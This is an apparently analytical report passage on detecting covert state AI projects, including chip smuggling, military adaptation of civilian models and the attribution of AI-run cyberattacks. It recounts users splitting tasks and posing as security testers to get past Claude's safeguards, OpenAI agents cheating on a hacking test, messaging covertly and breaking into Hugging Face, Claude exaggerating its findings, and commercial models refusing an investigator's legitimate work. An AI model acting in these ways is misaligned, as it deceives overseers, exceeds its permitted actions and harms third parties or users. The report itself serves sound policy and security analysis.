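Teague and colleagues think infrared cameras would probably miss a working undersea data centre except in shallow, calm water, but building and repairing one could still reveal it. Microsoft's full-scale test module drew only 240 kilowatts, so the 140 MW example would need almost 600 of them. There are only about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, most of them trackable by radio transponder, and other vessels would have to return to the site when equipment failed. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely. Those are easier to staff and repair, but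 they also have to get rid of their heat.

### What smuggling shows about tracking chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because very few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they use. But chips are much harder to track once they leave the factory. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have moved large numbers of them anyway.

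In one proven case, the Texas company Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The Cipher Brief reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The scheme used falsified shipping records, and more than $50 million of its funding came from China by wire transfer.

Far fewer chips may have arrived than the headline figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 H100s that, according to the plea deal, probably reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by two other cases on Epoch's list, they would be worth $44 million. The rest of the headline figure may include H200s, seized goods and failed shipments. The 1,776 chips are less than 2 per cent of the 100,000 that the training run would need.

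The largest cases are still allegations. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch allows in its calculation that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. The two cases make up about nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of diverted or missing chips.

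To estimate total smuggling, Epoch has to guess how much goes undetected. Its central assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that outsiders have detected about 25 per cent. It combines the resulting estimate with a separate one based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells.

| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled into China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
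| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates of smuggled chips broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch used part of CNAS's method. On Epoch's central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute.

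Chips can still be moved after a data centre passes inspection. In December 2025, the news site The Information reported that smugglers had set up "phantom data centres" in Southeast Asia, passed inspection and then moved the chips to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of this.

None of these figures shows that smuggled chips are going to a secret government project. Epoch thinks most pass through middlemen, whom journalists have been able to find and interview because selling the chips is legal inside China. Some buyers leave public records. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, uses contract records to link restricted chips to Chinese universities, one of which has supplied a marine design institute owned by China's state shipbuilder. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case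 for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from procurement documents that the PLA itself is acquiring advanced American chips. A secret project would be unlikely to publish such documents.

A state can obtain chips for a secret project without smuggling them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States imposed a further licensing requirement in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American rules. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports itself. In April 2026, Epoch AI described American controls as looser again on paper, with an uncertain effect on legal shipments. China also makes its own AI chips, which never pass through foreign customs. It could move imported or domestic chips to a secret site without breaking an export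 rule.

### How large a project could stay hidden, and for how long

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. It can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although it considers those near the upper end difficult to hide. Its rough maximum for a hidden project is the number of AI chips that nobody can trace to an owner, about a million. A million H100s in one place would draw 1.4 gigawatts, twice as much as Prometheus, so a project that somehow obtained them all would probably have to spread them out.

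In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligent AI. The group has estimated how much compute China could divert if it started a year before the deal and both countries acted competently. The 80 per cent range, quoted in a comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

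That is 15 times the size of the example in this section, but it assumes a world with many more chips. For 1.5 million H100-equivalents to be no more than 1.4 per cent of the total, the world would need over 100 million, compared with about 22 million at the end of 2025 on Epoch's figures. According to a reply in the discussion, the 1.5 million doesn't allow for the chance of detection. "Unambiguous" is also a high standard, and the United States might strongly suspect a project well before it had proof. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

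At the top of the range, the secret project would have about a seventieth of the world's compute. If everyone else were developing AI at full speed, the project would need far better methods to get ahead. It would be more dangerous if its rivals had agreed to slow down, because it would then need much less compute to catch up.

These estimates describe how much a state could hide but give little information about how long it could hide it. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres take just under two years to go from empty land to operation. With a 145-day training run, a new site of that size might have to stay secret for almost two and a half years. If the chance of exposure were 30 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the project would have a 42 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. A project that moved into an existing civilian data centre and already had its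 chips would have to hide only the training run, and its chance would be 87 per cent. The real difference could be larger, because construction is the stage most visible to satellites, suppliers and builders.

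## Signs that civilian AI is being turned to weapons

A state that already runs a capable civilian model can give it a military use without building anything. Software that counts lorries in satellite photographs for a freight company can count missile launchers if it is trained on different examples. The armed forces might train the model further on their own data, connect it to their sensors and send it to units as a software update. This adaptation is the hardest step to see from outside, because the data centre would look the same from above and draw about the same power.

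### Why AI is harder to watch than nuclear technology

Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart, but some are much easier to monitor than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions differ in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, and adding them takes time. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart by all four measures. The chips and most of the training are the same for both purposes, the model can stay in the same building, and conversion may take only days.

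Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe stress that inspectors who examine a widely used technology learn about much more than the weapon they came to check, so states refuse to let them in. Wide use also hampers observers without inspection rights, who have to search through far more innocent activity.

The two researchers sorted 24 technologies by these variables, some in more than one period. AI was not among them, so its row in the table is their forecast.

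| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, 1957 to 1970 | High | Low | Treaty that states checked with their own intelligence |
| Space, 1970 to 2020 | Low | High | Talks on anti-satellite weapons, but no agreement |
| Nuclear, 1945 to 2020 | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, 1953 to 2020 | Low | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Ban without verification |
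| AI | Low | High | No effective controls expected |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so civilian and military uses are about as hard to tell apart in nuclear technology as in AI. But few countries have enrichment plants, and the plants are used for little else, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their armed forces. An inspector who examined a general-purpose AI model, however, might learn about logistics, intelligence and commercial products.

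Military and civilian uses of a technology can become harder or easier to tell apart over time. Early satellites had narrow purposes that American intelligence could identify, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. By contrast, American analysts struggled in the early 1960s to tell Soviet space rockets from long-range missiles because both used the same boosters and launch sites, but the difference became obvious once the missiles moved into underground silos. Military AI could likewise become easier to recognise if armed forces came to rely on special chips or separate computing centres, but Vaynman and Volpe expect the differences to stay hidden in the code. They suggest watching how states behave instead of what they possess, although this may reveal military use only after it has caused harm.

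### The physicist who noticed missing papers

The disappearance of published research can also reveal a secret project. Until the Second World War, physicists published freely on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, could still cite recent papers, most of them from abroad, to argue for military research.

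In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, came across some recent foreign journals while serving in the armed forces. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He was right about the weapon, and American physicists had begun to withhold such papers in 1940.

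Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Moscow also had better evidence, because Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The missing papers may have had little to do with the Soviet government's order to resume uranium research in September 1942.

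Another possible explanation was that the war had moved many physicists to radar and other urgent work, which would also have reduced the number of published papers. Flerov's inference was still strong because publications in a busy field had dropped off all at once, and he knew which results should have followed.

The same inference from silence is weaker for AI, because frontier companies routinely withhold their methods from competitors. Silence would be more informative if specialists in a narrow subject, such as tracking submarines with machine learning, stopped publishing at about the same time while their colleagues abroad continued.

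### Weapons research behind civilian institutes

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, and then expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and medicines, did much of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites the network as a precedent for hiding the purpose of research from the researchers. Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a deputy head who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A visitor could have interviewed most of the staff and heard the cover story from people who believed it.

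In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military microbiology facility in the city, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, accepted the Soviet explanation.

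President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible. By then Meselson had access to the city, and he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility and that livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

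Outside investigators couldn't map the victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk for more than a decade. The map then showed that the anthrax had leaked from a Soviet military site, but it didn't reveal the weapons work at civilian institutes. Western governments learned about that work mainly from defectors, beginning with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Insiders may matter even more for detecting military use of AI, because a military model that fails in testing leaves no victims to map.

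### Signs to look for, and their innocent explanations

Adapting a civilian model for weapons changes what people and organisations do, even if the building that houses it stays the same. The table lists signs of these changes that outsiders might notice.

| Sign | What it might mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | The armed forces want a civilian model for targeting or planning | They want it for payroll, medical care or translation |
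| Hiring | An AI company recruits radar or missile engineers | It is entering the space or aviation business |
| Exercises and doctrine | Units train with AI tools, and manuals give those tools a role in combat | The forces are experimenting, or want to impress a rival |
| Test ranges | Groups of vehicles or drones manoeuvre without visible operators | Engineers are testing rescue, farming or delivery machines |
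| Researchers who stop publishing | They have joined a secret project | They have moved to a company that guards its trade secrets |
| Sudden classification | The government has found a military use for open research | It fears foreign theft, or wants to protect personal data |

Public displays of military AI need particular care as evidence, because a government can use them to exaggerate its abilities, just as it can use secrecy to hide them. Experts told Euronews in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear, even though the country has publicly displayed autonomous drones, naval weapons and "robot dogs".

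AI may also make hiring a weaker sign of a weapons project. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that, in tests, models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts. If a model can replace some of these experts, a weapons project needs to recruit fewer people, and fewer people can later talk about it.

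### What procurement notices show about China

The PLA advertises many of its purchases, an unusually direct source for researchers. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. Of the 273 suppliers they identified, only 8 per cent appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists. Most were private technology companies, so a list of known arms manufacturers would have missed them.

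A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and their institutes were still the leading suppliers among the 1,560 winning organisations, but universities and private companies with no obvious state ownership also won many contracts. Procurement notices can also name the model involved. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek.

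This is good evidence that China's armed forces are buying civilian AI in many areas. But like the PLA's published requests, the contracts don't prove that the systems work, and they reveal little about any secret programme. If the notices suddenly stopped, observers would face Flerov's problem again, because they couldn't tell whether the PLA was hiding an important project or had changed its publication rules.

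The United States pursues military AI openly. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and in July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese analyst who applied the table above to the United States would find many signs in procurement, hiring, exercises and doctrine. These signs alone therefore can't show that a state has a covert programme. A mismatch between what a state says publicly and what it does would be stronger evidence.

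Even in the United States, Google's part in Maven became widely known only in 2018, after employees objected. Thousands signed a letter of protest, and Google let the contract lapse. Employees could see a change of use that satellite images would not show, but workers in an authoritarian state would take a much greater risk by speaking out.

### Missile software in a developer's records

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can see some of the military work people do with it. In September 2026, Anthropic described six cases (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) in which people had used Claude for work connected with conventional weapons.

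In the Yemeni case, a cell in the north of the country had three missile and rocket programmes. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers and gave several copies separate roles. They concealed the purpose of the software and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies. It has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service.

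Governments and United Nations panels have usually pieced such programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources. In this case, a company learned about a failed test while the engineers were still trying to explain it. Its records also contained evidence of what the work was for, which a photograph of a launch site may not show.

In another of the six cases, a user in China was developing software to plan attacks on radars and air defences. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This small change made the purpose clear, but no outside observer would have noticed it. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

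Even a developer has trouble recognising military work. A Russian group building software for attack drones had nine accounts, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. A buyer for Russian defence customers sent requests for quotations and supplier searches that looked mundane individually. In a biological case, a grant application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to alter a virus at a military institute. The work could have helped develop vaccines or made the virus more dangerous, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

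As with Anthropic's distillation claims, outsiders can't check the underlying records. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. The company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it polices them well. But it also admitted that its safeguards had let some of the cell's requests through, which reflects poorly on its policing.

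The security researcher Bruce Schneier took the Yemeni account seriously, writing "Expect more of this" in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026). A reader replied that student rocket clubs already do comparable work without AI. If so, Claude may have made less difference to the cell than the account suggests, but Claude's records would be just as useful for discovering the programme.

### What open-weight models conceal

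If the cell had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have had a record of the work or been able to block a request, close an account or learn that the rocket test had failed. Investigators would have had to rely on traditional sources, such as recovered hardware, purchase records, intercepted messages and informants.

Several of the actors that Anthropic describes already had tools or models that did not depend on Claude. The Yemeni cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude, so it still had the toolkit after losing its accounts. The Chinese user with the Taiwan scenario also ran a separate model on an internal network. In a surveillance case, a developer used Claude to design a monitoring platform, but the customer ran the finished product with a local model, so banning the developer's account did not affect it.

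Closed models don't guarantee a record either. Some providers agree to keep none of a business customer's data, and a reseller used such a service to hide the content of biological research. Even when there is a record, the company holding it may not share it. If Chinese engineers use a Chinese company's online model for weapons work, the company may see it but is unlikely to warn the US government.

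This limits what the six cases can show. They are evidence that some weapons developers use American models and that AI developers sometimes catch them, but they give little indication of how many others use open weights. Well-resourced states have the most chips and engineers for running models privately, so AI developers' records are likely to reveal small or careless projects more often than the state programmes that governments worry about most.

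### AI for hiding and finding other weapons programmes

AI may also affect how easily states can conceal nuclear or biological weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that it will help both proliferators and inspectors. A proliferator could use it to replace some of the scarce specialists a bomb project needs and to simulate work that would otherwise require visible tests. Inspectors could use it to search satellite images, find suspicious patterns in trade data and distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes.

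Allison and Herzog expect concealment and detection to improve at different rates. Companies develop general-purpose AI for profit, and their progress also helps anyone who wants to hide a programme. Detection has tended to improve in bursts after a failure came to light, as when Iraq was found in 1991 to have a large secret nuclear programme.

They represent this race with two scores. Ability to hide starts at 20 and can rise to 120, and ability to detect starts at 50. The difference between them determines the chance of discovery, which changes sharply when the scores are close. With current detection methods, an undeclared programme has about a 98 per cent chance of discovery if detection is 10 points ahead, 55 per cent if the scores are equal, and 12 per cent if hiding is 10 points ahead.

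The model also assumes that more states will try to build a bomb in secret when they expect to get away with it. On that assumption, it gives these chances of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

| Speed of AI progress | Initial doubling time for ability to hide | Detection improves at its usual pace | Large, early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
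| Disruptive | 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Investment in detection works well in the slower scenarios but much less well in the fastest one. There, at the usual pace of detection, the ability to hide overtakes the ability to detect after about 13 months. The large investment delays this by only about four months, and the ability to hide then grows too quickly for later upgrades to catch up. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments in such a world would gain more by restricting the enabling technology or reducing states' desire for the bomb.

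These percentages are not forecasts. The scores have no natural unit, and the two researchers chose many of the values because they seemed plausible. The researchers also assume that states decide independently, although one country's bomb project may well prompt its neighbour to start another. The useful result is that timing matters, which holds whether the true figure is 59 or 40 per cent.

The fastest scenario is also open to doubt, because a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large facilities that give off detectable traces. Allison and Herzog allow for such limits by capping the ability to hide, but their cap is more than twice the starting level of detection. They also discuss the political scientist Alexander Montgomery's objection that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. They reply that AI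 is different because so many people already use it at work. That experience may help with design and calculation, but it doesn't give people practice in handling plutonium.

Biological weapons need much less space and material, so physical limits are less reassuring. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to help investigators recognise engineered organisms and unusual purchases, but also to help violators disguise their research and mislead the systems that search for it. They add that publicising detection methods shows violators what to avoid.

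## Recognising an AI-run attack and finding who is behind it

A state may hide an AI programme, but if it uses the AI to break into foreign networks, it gives its victims evidence to study. They have to find out whether an attack is under way, whether AI is carrying it out and who is responsible. Each answer depends on different evidence, so a government can be sure of one and know almost nothing about the others.

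Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, took online services down on Thursday 26 November 2026 after an attack. By Monday, ministers were calling the attack deliberate. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools, then said the government was confirming it. Downing Street's statement was more cautious, and nobody named a suspect.

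| Question | Useful evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is an attack under way? | Unusual sign-ins, new administrator accounts, large transfers of data | Faulty software and authorised security tests look similar |
| Is AI carrying it out? | An AI provider's records, captured notes or instructions, fast reactions to unexpected obstacles | Ordinary scripts are also fast |
| Who is responsible? | Servers, payments, choice of targets, mistakes, informants | Groups share tools and can plant false clues |

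Speed alone is weak evidence of AI. In 2003, a small program called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. Rapid adaptation is a better sign, because a script tends to fail in situations its author didn't foresee, and a person needs time to think. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which made AI a more plausible explanation in the pensions case. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

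### What models can do without human help

It also matters whether any existing model could have carried out the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

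Open-weight models are not far behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British and American assessment from July in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulation of the same kind once in ten attempts.

In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. The newest test results, from 1 December, are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test used a better-defended network called Zero Energy, in which the designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. The NCSC had reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

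| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open weights) | 32-step network | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

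GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try 1,000 similar networks for $168,000.

Real networks may be harder or easier to attack than AISI's simulated one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that some standard Windows protections were off, and that a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. No security team, human or AI, was responding to the attack. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the test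 provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

### Quiet intruders and noisy ones

Even before they had AI, state hackers could stay hidden for years. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies reported that a group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies attributed the group to the Chinese state and believed it was preparing to disrupt American communications, energy, transport and water systems in a crisis or war. The intruders relied mainly on real users' accounts and on administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so their activity resembled routine maintenance. China denies responsibility, and a Chinese state cybersecurity centre has described Volt Typhoon as a criminal ransomware group.

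The AI-run attacks that defenders have described so far are much easier to notice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that current models' attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect. The FBI said something similar in November about ARTEX, an open-source program that lets AI agents carry out most stages of an intrusion. But Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI also found some ARTEX users had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

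A defender can therefore miss an attack because it is quiet or because it is quick. Suppose a company checks its security alarms once a day. If each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing a quiet intruder, the intruder has about a 16 per cent chance of going unnoticed for five years. A noisy attack that takes three hours has an 88 per cent chance of finishing before the next check, even if that check would be certain to expose it. To catch the noisy attack in time, the company needs people or software that can respond at any hour.

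AI-run attacks may become less noisy. In the April test, AISI didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how well it could avoid detection if its operator told it to.

### GTG-1002: evidence from the AI provider

An AI provider sometimes has better evidence of AI involvement than the victim. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, run by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state.

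The operators chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and they divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. This deception worked at first, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, contacted some of the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and published its report on 13 November.

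Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tactical work. People selected the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. At its peak, the campaign sustained several requests a second, faster than a person could type them. Claude also produced much less text than it took in, which is consistent with sorting stolen data rather than explaining things to a human reader.

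The 80 to 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as work, and Anthropic doesn't define a unit. In one of the report's two examples with timings, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the short times are paired with each other and the long times with each other, people supplied about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time. Those minutes included the decision to attack, so people mattered more than their share of the time suggests. They also had to check the results, since Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

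Critics complained that Anthropic published very little that others could verify. Security companies usually publish technical traces with such a report, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same intruder. Anthropic's report contains none, and it doesn't name the victims or explain how the company connected the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding these details, such as protecting victims or a continuing investigation. It also has a commercial interest in the report's advice, because it sells the AI that the report recommends to defenders.

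The public evidence is therefore much stronger for AI involvement than for Chinese responsibility. Anthropic could see Claude's activity in its own records, but it has not published its evidence of who was behind the accounts.

### The Hugging Face attack: nobody ordered it

In July 2026, an AI owned by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI did not at first know that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events inside OpenAI from a talk the company gave at a security conference in August.

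| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During a training run, an OpenAI agent with an impossible task attacks an internal software service and discovers that it can leave files there. Other agents later use the service as a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents gain indirect access to the internet. |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. OpenAI repairs it and deletes their messages, but four days later agents find another way to communicate. |
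| Mid-July | Agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI contacts it to ask whether OpenAI is among the victims. |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an intrusion in its own network and links it to a cybersecurity evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators have found. Hugging Face has already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible. |
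| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

Hugging Face worked out without OpenAI's help that it was under attack and that AI was carrying out the attack. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts linked several of them. Investigators then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. They first tried commercial models, but these refused to process the attack code because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run itself. Hugging Face still couldn't tell which model had carried out the attack.

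OpenAI (2026) said that its models attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to cheat in a test of hacking ability and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But the attack looked hostile from the victim's side, because the intruder stole credentials, spread through several groups of computers and left decoy activity.

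Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed their instructions to find complex routes through a computer system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and says that an internal research model was the main driver. Under both accounts, OpenAI is responsible for the agents it was running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

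An attack can thus come from a country's leading AI laboratory without the laboratory or the government having ordered it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, China would have had evidence of a skilled attack from American systems, and the US government could have honestly denied knowing about it. OpenAI took four days after the public disclosure to recognise that the agents were its own. In a tense period, a government might have to decide how to respond sooner than that, which is one argument for crisis channels.

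There have been other cases. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the institute's own test agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, and describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. Meta reported in August that its AI had hacked another company. Analysts investigating an AI-run attack therefore have to consider that it may be an accident, as well as espionage or crime.

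### Why AI can make an attacker harder to identify

Anthropic and OpenAI identified their models' part in these attacks from their own records. As with weapons work, no provider has such records if the attacker runs an open-weight or stolen model privately. The Israeli security company Dream reported that up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking government systems in Taiwan in early July 2026, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records (summarised in *Dark models*, Lee, 2026). Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems but didn't name a culprit.

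This will matter more as open-weight models improve. Haigh expects them to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027. Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Chinese AI is already harder to trace, partly because its developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report criminal use of their products.

AI can also remove traces of human habits. Investigators have long looked at the hours intruders work, the holidays they take, their spelling mistakes and the way they write code. AI agents can work all night, and a model can write code in much the same style for any customer.

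Suppose an investigator initially thinks two groups, A and B, are equally likely to be behind an attack. The working hours are three times as likely if A did it as if B did, the coding style four times as likely, and the choice of servers five times as likely. If these clues are independent, the odds are 60 to 1 in favour of A, or a probability of about 98 per cent. If AI erases the first two clues, the odds fall to 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent. A government might impose sanctions at 98 per cent but hesitate at 83 per cent.

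Shared tools weaken the evidence further. A Chinese espionage group, a Chinese-speaking attacker who targeted South Korean banks and a gang in South Korea have all reportedly used ARTEX. The FBI found that ARTEX users prefer Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, because they are capable and cheap and have few observable safeguards against this type of work. These qualities would appeal to attackers anywhere, so the use of a Chinese model is poor evidence that an attacker is Chinese.

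### What still gives attackers away

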